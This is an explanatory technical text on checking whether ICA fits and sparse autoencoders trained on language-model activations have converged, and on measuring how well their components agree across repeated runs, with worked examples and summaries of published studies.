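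One way to check whether the fit has finished is to rotate each pair of components by 45 degrees, which also tests how sharply the data determine the two axes. If the pair's non-Gaussianity rises, the fit had stopped at or near a saddle, and one can restart FastICA from the rotated pair. With 768 components there are 294,528 pairs, which a computer can check using a subset of the tokens.

Another approach ignores the last step and looks at the slope of the objective. If components $i$ and $j$ turn together in their plane, the objective begins to change at a rate proportional to

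$$\gamma_{ij} = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[g(s_i)\,s_j - g(s_j)\,s_i\bigr].$$

At an optimum every $\gamma_{ij}$ is zero. The slope depends on the current fit, not on the steps that led to it, so taking small steps is not enough to pass this test. The test also takes little compute, because one matrix product gives the slopes for all pairs.

The slope of the objective has no natural unit, so it is hard to judge whether it is small enough. Dividing it by the curvature gives an estimate of the angle left to rotate. For the two equal sources, the total excess kurtosis of the two components at an angle $t$ from the sources is $k(3+\cos 4t)/2$. The slope is $-2k\sin 4t$, the curvature is $-8k\cos 4t$, and their ratio is $\tan(4t)/4$. At 5 degrees, this gives an estimate of 5.2 degrees. At 45 degrees, the slope is zero, as it is at a true optimum, but the curvature is positive, so the total kurtosis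 is at its minimum in this plane.

Gradient-based algorithms can stop once the largest slope is small enough. The methods Liu and Han suggest for recovering more components include preconditioned ICA, which Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort developed in 2018. It rescales the gradient by an approximation of the curvature.

### Components that keep moving

Some components never satisfy the rule, however long the fit runs. For example, a component that alternates between two directions 10 degrees apart has a LIM of 0.015 at every iteration, so it looks like one that is still travelling. Comparing each row with its value two iterations earlier distinguishes them, because the difference is near zero for the alternating component and larger than a single step for the travelling one.

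A component that keeps moving can point to a problem with the data, and one likely cause is that the data are nearly Gaussian in that part of the space. The two terms of the update rule then nearly cancel, leaving mostly sampling noise, and re-orthogonalisation stretches this small remainder back to full length. A row can therefore jump a long way in one iteration because the data barely determine its direction. Slow or oscillating steps can also have other causes.

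Because the rows are perpendicular, one component cannot move alone. If 767 of the 768 had stopped completely, the last would be fixed too, apart from its sign. If 730 had stopped, the other 38 could keep turning, but only within a fixed 38-dimensional subspace. The fit would then have determined that subspace but not the axes within it.

### The fitting recipes of ICA Lens

Liu and Han found that plain FastICA was often slow or failed to converge on language-model activations. For each layer, they randomly sampled a million token positions from 10,000 documents, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens. They then changed the fitting procedure in three ways.

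Their first change was to divide each activation by its length before subtracting the mean and whitening. Language models produce extremely long vectors for a few tokens, and whitening depends on squared lengths. If one token in 10,000 has a vector 50 times as long as the others, it supplies about a fifth of the total squared length and strongly affects the whitened coordinates. Normalisation removes this influence, along with any information in the length itself. It also makes the scores depend on each other, because a strong score on one component lengthens the vector and so shrinks the other scores after division. The normalised activations therefore generally would not have independent sources, even if the raw ones did.

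Liu and Han also relaxed the stopping rule. A layer still passes if its largest LIM falls below 0.0001, but it now also passes if the 95th percentile of its LIM values does, so up to 38 of 768 components may still be changing. They keep these components but flag them as unstable and avoid relying on them for claims that depend on convergence. The flag is based only on the last iteration, so a component that happened to slow down then would not be flagged.

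For layers that failed both rules, they halved the number of components and fitted again, repeating this if necessary down to a minimum of 16. When scikit-learn's FastICA is set to find fewer components than there are dimensions, it first discards the directions of lowest variance. Liu and Han built their version on *fastica_torch*, which replicates that program. If ICA Lens retains this step, a fit with 384 components has lost half the dimensions before the search begins, and with them any rare concept that contributed little variance. Liu and Han treat the accepted number as a measure of how difficult a layer was to fit, and it is not an estimate of how many components the layer has.

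They tested the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Each cell below gives the number of accepted layers, with total iterations in brackets.

| Activations used | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, relaxed rule | Normalised, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 (3,431) | 9 (2,177) | 2 (3,431) | 9 (2,177) |
| 3,000 | 3 (3,294) | 5 (3,155) | 3 (3,294) | 5 (3,155) |
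| 10,000 | 2 (3,499) | 6 (3,206) | 4 (3,383) | 6 (3,206) |
| 100,000 | 7 (3,224) | 7 (3,055) | 9 (3,010) | 9 (2,710) |
| 1,000,000 | 2 (3,492) | 8 (3,107) | 6 (2,954) | 10 (2,741) |

With a million activations, the two changes together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the iterations from 3,492 to 2,741, or by 21.5 per cent. Normalisation alone accounts for six of the eight extra layers. The other two pass because the rule is easier to satisfy, which also cuts the iterations from 3,107 to 2,741 by stopping the fit sooner on the same data. With 100,000 activations, normalisation does not change the number of layers that pass the strict rule. The table gives one count per setting, without repeated fits to show how much the counts vary, so a difference of one or two layers means little.

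If every rejected layer ran to the iteration limit, the totals imply a limit of about 300 per layer. In that case, the eight normalised layers that passed the strict rule with a million activations needed more than 200 iterations on average, so at least some of them would have failed under scikit-learn's default limit of 200.

More data did not make convergence more likely. With normalised activations, nine layers passed the strict rule on 1,000 activations and eight on a million; the lowest count was five, on 3,000. A sample of 1,000 is barely larger than the number of dimensions, and at that size ICA finds components with high kurtosis even in pure noise. FastICA can still converge on them, because the rule tests only whether the algorithm's estimates have stopped changing on the given sample.

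It is unclear whether the fits that people can download have converged. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, the page that accompanies the released components for GPT-2 Small, lists 768 components for each layer, fitted to 5,468,216 tokens in 20 iterations. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 2,304 components and 50 iterations for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google. A stopping rule based on LIM would be very unlikely to end every layer's fit at the same iteration, so these fits probably ran for a fixed number of iterations. Twenty is also far fewer than the layers needed in the experiment. Neither page gives LIM values or identifies which components had converged. A user can check by collecting activations, running one more iteration from the released rotation and measuring how far each row turns.

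### Convergence in sparse autoencoders

SAE training has no equivalent of the FastICA rule. It adjusts the weights after each small batch of activations, and because every batch is different, the components keep shifting slightly even near an optimum. People usually stop training when the loss, which combines the reconstruction error with any sparsity penalty, levels off.

The loss is an average over all tokens, so rare components hardly affect it. Learning a component that is active on one token in 100,000 and reduces the squared error there by 10 per cent lowers the average error by about one part in a million, which is too small to see on a loss curve. The curve can therefore be flat while many rare components are still changing. Rare components also have fewer training examples. In a training run of 500 million tokens, this one would be active on only 5,000.

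A more direct check is to save the SAE at several points in training and compute the cosine similarity between each component's vectors at consecutive points. High similarity late in training is weak evidence that the fit has finished if the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, falls towards zero at the end, as it often does. If the learning rate falls by a factor of 100, the components move about 100 times less per step, whether or not they are near their final values. It is better to compare versions saved before the learning rate falls, or to resume training at the earlier rate and see whether the components move.

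An extreme case is a dead latent, an SAE component whose score stays at zero on every token over a long stretch of training. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so in a standard SAE the error gives no signal to change its vectors. Because the vectors stay the same, the component looks perfectly converged when saved versions are compared, when it has only stopped learning. A convergence report for an SAE should therefore include how often each component was active. Some training recipes restart dead components or add a term to the loss that revives them.

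Training for longer can finish a fit, but separate runs can still disagree afterwards, as the experiments on repeated training show.

### From "converged" to "reliable"

Inferring that a component is reliable because its fit converged requires assuming that a small last step means the fit is close to an optimum, that this optimum is a good one, that another random start would lead to the same optimum, and that fitting on different text would too.

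A single fit provides evidence on the first two premises. The ratio of successive turns estimates the distance left. Turning pairs of components by 45 degrees reveals many of the bad stopping points, but not all, because a fit can be at the best angle in every plane and still be at a worse optimum than another start would have found.

Testing the third premise requires more fits. A fit satisfies the stopping rule if it settles at any of the equally good local optima that Himberg and Hyvärinen warned about. Liu and Han report no comparison of fits from different seeds, so their results don't show how many of the converged components would reappear with a different seed. ICA Lens' *Future projects* list proposes comparing fits to different collections of text, but to find more components than a single fit can return.

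The result for 1,000 activations counts against the fourth premise. Nine layers passed the strict rule, so if each kept all 768 components, 6,912 components converged. It would be rash to expect most of them to reappear in a fit to another thousand tokens. Without evidence from other fits and other data, we can't infer that components are reliable because they converged.

A component that failed to converge may still be reliable. For example, a component that turns by 1.15 degrees in the last iteration has a LIM of 0.0002 and fails the rule, but it may be moving back and forth within about a degree of a well-determined direction. That movement would make little difference to someone using the component to find passages about a topic. Liu and Han keep the flagged components for inspection because some may still respond to a recognisable pattern. We don't know how many do, because their audit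 of labels sampled only converged components.

Repeated fits can also provide evidence that a component from an unconverged fit is reliable. If ten fits with different random starts all stop early and all contain nearly the same direction, the starting points can't explain the agreement, and the failure to meet the threshold matters little. Disagreement between unfinished fits is much less informative, because they might have reached the same direction if they had continued. In that case, one can continue each fit from its last rotation, which scikit-learn accepts as a starting point, and compare the fits again once they have converged.

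## Measuring agreement between runs

The order of components is arbitrary, so component 212 in one run has no particular connection to component 212 in the next. Comparing runs therefore requires a method for matching components and then a measure of how closely the matched components agree. Both choices affect the result.

### Clustering the components of many runs

The program that Himberg and Hyvärinen wrote for this purpose, ICASSO, runs FastICA $M$ times, usually on the same data with a new random start each time, and puts the components of all the runs in one pool. It measures the similarity of two components by the absolute correlation of their scores. This doesn't require computing the scores. If the rows of $W$ are the reading vectors from all the runs and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, the correlations are the entries of

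$$C = W\,\Sigma\,W^\top,$$

because ICA scales every score to unit variance.

The program then clusters the components. Each component starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity until the number of clusters the user requested remains. A component that appears in every run should form a tight cluster with one member per run. A cluster's quality index $I_q$ is the average similarity within it minus the average similarity between its members and all other components in the pool.

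Suppose that three runs return two components each, and that these form two clusters. The correlations between different members are 0.98 in one cluster and 0.60 in the other, and the similarity between the clusters averages 0.10. The average within a cluster covers all nine ordered pairs, including the three that pair a component with itself, so

$$I_q = \frac{3 + 6\times 0.98}{9} - 0.10 = 0.89, \qquad I_q = \frac{3 + 6\times 0.60}{9} - 0.10 = 0.63.$$

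A component's similarity with itself is always 1. In a cluster with one member per run, these self-pairs contribute $1/M$ to the index, even if the members have nothing in common. With ten runs and the same correlations, the second cluster would have an index of 0.54 instead of 0.63, so values from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. The distortion is largest for a cluster with a single member, whose index is close to 1 although its component appeared only once.

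Cluster sizes therefore need checking too. Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, applied ICASSO to brain scans of two people, using ten settings of between 10 and 100 runs. For one scan, FastICA's best median index was a high 0.95, but 21 of its 120 clusters across the ten settings had more or fewer members than there were runs. InfoMax had no such clusters.

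Components are easier to match between full ICA fits to the same data, where each fit has as many components as there are whitened dimensions. The scores within each fit are uncorrelated and together span the whole space, so the squared correlations of one component with all the components of another fit add up to 1. If one of these correlations exceeds 0.71, its square is more than half the total, so no other component in that fit can correlate as strongly with the first. The same holds in the other direction, so a correlation above 0.71 identifies a unique match, although the two components may still differ considerably.

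Himberg and Hyvärinen tested ICASSO on a two-minute recording of magnetic fields around a person's head. They reduced its 122 channels to 20 dimensions, ran FastICA 15 times and grouped the resulting components into 20 clusters. Eleven clusters stood out from the rest. The two best were eye movements, the third was the heartbeat, and two others came from biting. The seventh was a digital watch, which FastICA recovered reliably because it was a real signal in the recording, even though it had nothing to do with the brain. The fourth cluster was also reliable and ranked in the top four again when they repeated the analysis, but nobody could explain it. A high index is a reason to look for a component's source, but it does not identify it.

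The ranking also depended on choices in the procedure. The biting components became less reliable when the researchers switched their measure of non-Gaussianity from kurtosis to one based on the hyperbolic tangent. Statistical indices for choosing the number of clusters also disagreed, giving 9, 12 and 21 in one test. Himberg and Hyvärinen leave this number to the user, who can look at several groupings.

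Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, also applied ICASSO to word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, whereas activations depend on context. They used 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of three languages, with ten runs and 300 clusters per language. The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. Most clusters therefore fell short of 0.8, although it is not a very strict standard: a cluster with ten members and no similarity to other clusters reaches it with an average correlation of 0.78 between its members. When Li and colleagues tried to extend the study to BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, ICA did not converge, which they attributed mainly to a shortage of data.

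### Taking one component from each run

In ICASSO, a cluster can contain two components from one run and none from another. RAICAR, short for Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility, prevents this. Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011) describe the method in *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*. RAICAR first finds the two components from different runs with the highest absolute correlation. It then adds the best match for this pair from each remaining run, removes the set, and repeats the process with the components that are left. The reproducibility of a set is the average correlation between its members.

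Every set must include a component from every run, so if a component is missing from some runs, its set includes poor substitutes from those runs, which lower its average. Sets formed later are made from the components left over from earlier sets, so a low score near the end of the list may be partly due to the matching.

Users then need a cut-off for reproducibility. *The human vestibular cortex*, a brain-imaging study that ran ICA 30 times, used RAICAR's default correlation of 0.5. Pendse and colleagues object that such cut-offs are arbitrary, especially since reproducibility is much lower across different people than across repeated runs on one person. They instead shuffle the components from all the runs, divide them into artificial runs of the original size, and repeat the matching. Doing this many times gives a distribution of reproducibility values, which they use to calculate a p-value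 for each set of matched components from the real runs.

The comparison is stricter than it looks, because the shuffled runs still contain real matches. If a component returned in each of 50 runs and its copies are dealt at random among 50 artificial runs, about 32 of those runs will receive at least one. About 40 per cent of the pairs in its matched set can therefore still be pairs of true copies. The test therefore measures whether a component returned once per run more regularly than a random deal would produce. If most of the other components are also reproducible, the shuffled values rise, and a moderately reproducible component may fail even though it would have passed if the others were less reproducible. The test also can't show what ICA would find in data without structure, because all the shuffled components come from the real data.

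### Matching the components of sparse autoencoders

For SAEs, researchers usually compare writing vectors by their cosine similarity. The simplest measure takes each component of run A and finds the most similar one in run B:

$$m_i = \max_j\, \cos\bigl(w_i^{A}, w_j^{B}\bigr).$$

Several components of A may have the same best match in B. To prevent this, one can require a one-to-one pairing and choose the one with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of components. Song and colleagues report that one comparison took a few hours for dictionaries of 65,536 components.

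An optimal pairing overall can be a bad one for a particular component. Take two components in each run, with these similarities:

| | First component of B | Second component of B |
|---|---|---|
| First component of A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Second component of A | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both components of A are most similar to the first component of B, but the Hungarian algorithm can match that component only once. Pairing first with first and second with second gives a total similarity of 1.00, while the crossed pairing gives 1.05, so the algorithm chooses the crossed one. The first component of A then gets a similarity of 0.20, even though B contains a component with a similarity of 0.90. The highest cosine similarity is therefore a better guide to whether a particular component came back. One-to-one pairing is useful for comparing whole dictionaries because it shows when B has one component where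 A has two.

The choice of matching method may make little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best cosines with Hungarian matching, the two sets of matched components overlapped by about 98 per cent.

Song and colleagues summarise a comparison by the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing, which they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $F$ components,

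$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac1F \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \bigl|\cos\bigl(w_i^{A}, w_{\pi(i)}^{B}\bigr)\bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, they average the result over all pairs of runs. Despite the name, the quantity is an average of cosines between vectors, and it involves no correlation of scores.

The absolute value in PW-MCC comes from ICA, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. The sign matters in an SAE because scores can't be negative, so components that write along $w$ and $-w$ push the reconstruction in opposite directions. PW-MCC would still count them as a perfect match. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sign.

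An average also conceals how agreement is distributed. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every component returned with a cosine of 0.80, or that four fifths returned exactly and the rest had no counterpart at all. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore give each component its own figure. They choose one run as the anchor, compare it with $N$ others, and estimate the component's reappearance probability as the share of those runs that contain a match:

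$$\hat p_i = \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_j \cos\bigl(w_i^{(0)}, w_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge \theta\Bigr].$$

The bracket equals 1 if run $k$ has a component whose cosine similarity with component $i$ of the anchor is at least $\theta = 0.7$, and 0 otherwise.

This threshold corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, so components from two runs can both match the same component in a third run and still be 91 degrees apart. A chain of matches therefore doesn't establish that all its components are similar. Comparing every run with a single anchor run avoids chains but leaves out components that are missing from the anchor. Repeating the comparison with other anchors can include them.

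### Cosines and correlations can disagree

ICASSO compares components by their scores, while the measures used for SAEs compare their vectors. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about whether runs agree when activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. Two runs return the reading vectors $(0.3, 0.954)$ and $(0.3, -0.954)$. Their cosine is $0.09 - 0.91 = -0.82$, so they point in roughly opposite directions. But their scores depend mostly on the first coordinate, which varies far more. The covariance of the scores is $100\times 0.09 - 0.91 = 8.09$ and each score has a variance of 9.91, so their correlation is $+0.82$. Taking absolute values would turn both the cosine and the correlation into 0.82 and hide the difference between them.

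A high cosine can be just as misleading. In the same data, the reading vectors $(0.1, 0.995)$ and $(-0.1, 0.995)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have almost no correlation. They could even belong to two different components of a single ICA fit, whose writing vectors would then point roughly along $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$, with a cosine of −0.98. The two components would therefore look nearly identical, uncorrelated or nearly opposite, depending on whether one compared their reading vectors, scores or writing vectors.

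The right comparison depends on what the component is for. The scores matter for finding passages about a topic, and the writing vector matters for changing the network's behaviour by adding the component to its activations. For SAEs, it is best to compute score correlations from the actual scores on a common set of tokens, because the matrix formula for ICA ignores the fact that the encoder sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero.

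One can also compare the tokens with the most extreme scores on each component. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, set out to compare two ICA runs on 512-dimensional word vectors this way. For each component, they define one set of the $k$ highest-scoring words and another of the $k$ lowest-scoring words. Overlap between such sets is easy to interpret, but it covers only the ends of the distribution, so two components may share their top twenty words and still score thousands of other words differently.

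### How much agreement chance produces

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. In 768 dimensions this is 0.036. But a search for the best match among many candidates picks out the largest of many cosines. For $F$ random directions a rough upper figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}},$$

which gives 0.16 for a dictionary of 16,384. The average best cosine is slightly lower, at about 0.14. Even the most similar of all 268 million pairs between two random dictionaries of this size would have a cosine of only about 0.21.

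These figures help interpret the lowest values in a PW-MCC comparison. Song and colleagues found matched pairs with absolute cosines as low as 0.065 in dictionaries of 16,384 components for Pythia-160M, a small language model that also has 768 dimensions. Random vectors would score higher if each could be matched to its most similar vector in the other set, even if that vector was already in another pair. The Hungarian algorithm must give every component a different partner, so some components end up with poor matches.

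A threshold of 0.7 is far above anything that random directions in 768 dimensions produce. It offers much less protection if the two runs have found the same small subspace and chosen their axes in it arbitrarily. In a plane, take two perpendicular axes from one run and two from another, and disregard signs. The second pair is the first turned by some angle, and since any turn beyond 45 degrees brings an axis closer to the other one, the best matches are never more than 45 degrees apart. Their absolute cosines are therefore always at least 0.707. If the angle is random, they average

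$$\frac{\sin 45^\circ}{\pi/4} = 0.90.$$

Two runs that agree only on the plane will therefore always pass a threshold of 0.7. Higher thresholds work better, but a single comparison is still weak evidence.

| Threshold for the absolute cosine | Chance that randomly turned axes in a plane pass |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 18% |

If the sign counts, as in the reappearance probability, a direction in the plane has a match at 0.7 about half the time, because both candidates may point away from it. That is still a lot of agreement for axes that the data don't determine.

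More runs help distinguish a well-determined axis from an arbitrary one in a plane. If the axes from nine further runs are arbitrary and independent, the chance that all nine have a cosine above 0.9 with the first run's axis is 0.7 per cent. The cosines should also be reported individually, because arbitrary axes give values scattered between 0.71 and 1, while those for a well-determined axis should all be close to 1. Recording only whether each cosine exceeds 0.7 would hide this difference, since both kinds of axis would pass every time.

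The ICA example carries over exactly to whitened coordinates, where the cosine between two rows equals the correlation of their scores. For a plane in the original activation space, uneven variances change the relation between cosine and correlation, so one should choose between them before calculating the chance level for that measure.

### How many runs are enough

A component that matches in every comparison may still often fail to appear in other runs. If its true probability of reappearing is 0.75, and one run is compared with four others, it has a $0.75^4$, or 32 per cent, chance of matching in all four.

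If a component matches in all of $N$ independent comparisons, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on its probability of reappearing is $0.05^{1/N}$, because a component with any lower probability would match in all $N$ less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Runs, including the anchor | Matches | Lower 95% bound | Chance of a perfect record if the true probability is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 75% |
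| 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 0.72 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 19 of 19 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 59 of 59 | 0.95 | below 0.01% |

Raising the lower bound above 0.95 takes 59 matches out of 59, and a single failure means more runs are needed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs in their main experiment, which gives 95 comparisons. They count a component as stable if it matches in at least 91 of them. At exactly 91, the lower bound is about 0.91, so some components near the cut-off may reappear less often than the 95 per cent their definition requires.

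This calculation requires independent comparisons. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but one unusual run affects nine of them, so the pairs aren't 45 independent trials. The bound also applies only to a component chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 16,384 components and picks those with perfect records, some of those records will be partly due to luck. New runs would give a fairer estimate for the selected components.

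Far fewer runs are enough for other purposes. Song and colleagues say that two or three give a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC, which is plausible because each comparison already averages over thousands of components. Wei and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the quality index between 10 and 100 runs, and they cite an earlier RAICAR result that more than 20 were unnecessary for FastICA. However, their scans yielded only 12 and 8 components, too few to detect small changes. An index that levels off after ten runs also describes only how similar a cluster's members typically are, and a claim of 95 per cent requires a precise estimate of the probability that a particular component will appear in the next run.

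### Choosing one run or pooling several

After twenty runs, a researcher has twenty sets of components and usually wants to work with one. She can choose the run that agrees best with the others. Long, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent run selection for independent component analysis*, proposed a measure for this called cross inter-symbol interference, or cross-ISI. It multiplies the reading vectors of one run by the writing vectors of another, which gives an $n\times n$ matrix $G$ for runs with $n$ components each. If the runs agree up to order, sign and scale, $G$ has one non-zero entry in every row and column. The measure adds up everything else. In the form that *Multidimensional Comparisons Between Constrained ICA/IVA Algorithms for Multi-Subject fMRI Data Analysis* gives, it is

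$$\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\left[\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_j \frac{|g_{ij}|}{\max_p |g_{ip}|}-1\Bigr) + \sum_j\Bigl(\sum_i \frac{|g_{ij}|}{\max_p |g_{pj}|}-1\Bigr)\right].$$

The result is 0 for complete agreement and 1 if all the entries are equally large. The chosen run is the one with the lowest average over all comparisons that involve it. The method is fast because it requires no matching. *Cross-ISI for Consistent Run Selection*, a guide from the group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County that helped develop the method, calls it the fastest of three methods and says that in the cases tested it chooses the same run as the others or a better one.

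Cross-ISI gives one score for a whole run, so a run can score well and still contain a bad component. Suppose two runs agree perfectly except for one pair of components, which in the second run are rotated by 45 degrees within their plane. If those are the only two components, cross-ISI is 1, the worst possible value. With 20 components it is 0.005, and with 768 it is 0.0000034, even though the rotated pair agrees no better.

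The most typical run isn't necessarily the best. If most runs stop at the same poor optimum, a run that finds a better optimum will look like an outlier. The value of ICA's objective can reveal this, so it should be reported alongside the agreement between runs. UMBC also warns against preferring an algorithm because it gives the same answer every time. More flexible ICA algorithms tend to vary more between runs because their objectives are harder to optimise, but they can separate sources that a simpler algorithm can't. Long, Jia and colleagues describe the same trade-off between accuracy and consistency.

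Pooling keeps the best-supported components from all the runs. ICASSO represents each cluster by its centrotype, the member with the highest total similarity to the others. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider a set of these representatives better than the output of any single run. Another option is to average the members after aligning their signs, so that opposite vectors don't cancel. UMBC objects to centrotypes because a cluster may contain more than one kind of component, in which case a single representative loses information.

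Pooled components also may not work together as a decomposition. Suppose one run has the reading vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, another has the same axes turned by 45 degrees, and a researcher keeps $(1,0)$ from the first and $(0.71,0.71)$ from the second. In whitened data, the scores of these two components have a correlation of 0.71, although components of a single fit would be uncorrelated. Inverting the new pair of reading vectors gives $(1,-1)$ as the direction of the first writing vector, which has turned by 45 degrees even though its reading vector is unchanged. A pooled set is therefore suitable as a list of directions that recurred across runs, but anyone who wants to rebuild or edit activations should recompute the writing vectors and test how well the whole set reconstructs the data. Choosing a single run avoids this problem because its vectors were fitted together, and the researcher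 can still use the agreement scores to decide which of its components to trust.

The pooled result can also vary. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* used ICASSO to stabilise ICA on recordings of brain activity and repeated the whole procedure four times for each of five frequency bands. The researchers wanted to know which band best matched certain brain networks known from other scans, but the correlations varied so much between repetitions that the best band changed. They concluded that assigning a network to one band seemed arbitrary. Pooling twenty runs gives only one pooled result, so checking whether that result is stable requires pooling a second batch of runs.

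## What repeated training of sparse autoencoders has shown

In the first comparisons of SAEs trained from different seeds, small SAEs on GPT-2 with an ordinary sparsity penalty shared more than 90 per cent of their components. Paulo and Belrose (2025) cite these results in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, but they found much less agreement when they trained larger SAEs of the newer TopK type.

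### Components without a counterpart

Paulo and Belrose first trained two TopK SAEs, with 32,768 components each, on the output of one multi-layer perceptron in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. They paired the components one to one, once by reading vectors and once by writing vectors. They counted a component as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this strict definition, the SAEs shared 42 per cent of their components. Two SAEs with 131,000 components each, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

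Agreement on Pythia also fell with larger dictionaries or when more components could be active on each token, and it rose with longer training. The Llama experiment changed both the model and the dictionary size, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop from 42 to 30 per cent.

The cosine similarities fell into two groups. Shared components had a close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose call the other components orphans, and even their best match was usually almost unrelated. Adding more runs reduced the number of orphans only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the components in a run still appeared in none of the other eight.

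Some orphans were easy to interpret. A language model wrote a label for each component, and Paulo and Belrose scored each label by how well it separated passages that activate the component from passages that don't. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. Components that many runs shared had higher-scoring labels on average, but a single run can still miss an interpretable component. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as the list of features the model uses.

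### An average similarity of 0.80

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 16,384 components, 500 million tokens and three seeds for each type. They measured consistency with PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of components. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, at about 0.80. BatchTopK limits the number of active components across a batch of tokens instead of on each token.

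An average of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42 per cent can describe fairly similar dictionaries. In one pair of TopK runs, 83 per cent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, but Paulo and Belrose would reject any pair that scored below 0.7 or whose reading vectors disagreed. Their dictionary was also twice as large. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve. SAEs tuned for reconstruction alone may agree less.

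Agreement depended strongly on how often a component was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Components | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A component in the top row would be active between 50 and 1,200 times in 500 million training tokens. Some of these components may differ between runs because their training had not finished, and training on more text might make them more similar.

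Experiments on artificial data suggest that runs can also differ because an SAE with too few components can approximate the same data in different ways. Song and colleagues created 800 true writing vectors in ten groups of unequal frequency and trained SAEs with only 80 components. The number of components representing a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.34, so a group ten times as frequent as another had about 22 times as many. The rare groups had too few components to represent all their vectors, and the SAEs recovered those vectors poorly.

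How often a component is active only partly explains whether it is shared across SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active components tended to be shared by all nine of their SAEs, but that many orphans were active more often than the average shared component.

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. One reason is that users can't choose how many components to allow per token from reconstruction error alone, because allowing more always reduces it. On artificial data, agreement fell when this number was too high or too low. Another reason is that people reuse published SAEs and their labels, which is risky if a second run would have given different ones. Matched components with more similar vectors also had more similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of their labels from 1 to 10,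 and the average rating rose from 1.7 for pairs with the lowest cosine similarity to 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

This is a good reason to measure agreement when someone proposes a new type of SAE or publishes one for others to use. For a single applied project, Song and colleagues accept that longer training may be a better use of the same amount of computation. They also warn that agreement doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model, and that judging components by agreement could lead researchers to neglect rare ones, such as those for languages with little text. Their recovery score of 0.97 on artificial data came from a dictionary of exactly the right size, and nobody knows the right size for a language model.

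### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

An average doesn't show whether a particular component will reappear when an SAE is retrained. To estimate how likely that is, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens. All the runs used the activations in the same order, so only the initialization varied.

On average, a component matched in about 75 per cent of the other runs, and the distribution had a peak at each end. About 52 per cent of the components were stable, which means they matched in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, which means they matched in at most 5 per cent. The remaining 38 per cent fell between these two groups, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe relatively few components there. For the overall average to be 75 per cent, these components must have matched in about 60 per cent of the other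 runs on average. Another table in the paper gives 45 per cent stable and 8 per cent unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so small differences between settings deserve little weight.

Stable components matter more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues masked randomly chosen components by setting their scores to zero, and compared masking $N$ stable components with masking $4N$ unstable ones. Masking the stable ones caused a much larger drop in explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. It also worsened GPT-2's next-word predictions much more when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the damaged reconstructions.

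The stable components were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, so masking four times as many unstable components more than makes up for the difference in frequency. It doesn't make up for a difference in strength, and very high average scores were more common among the stable components. The test also averages over all tokens, so an unstable component could matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active and still barely change the average.

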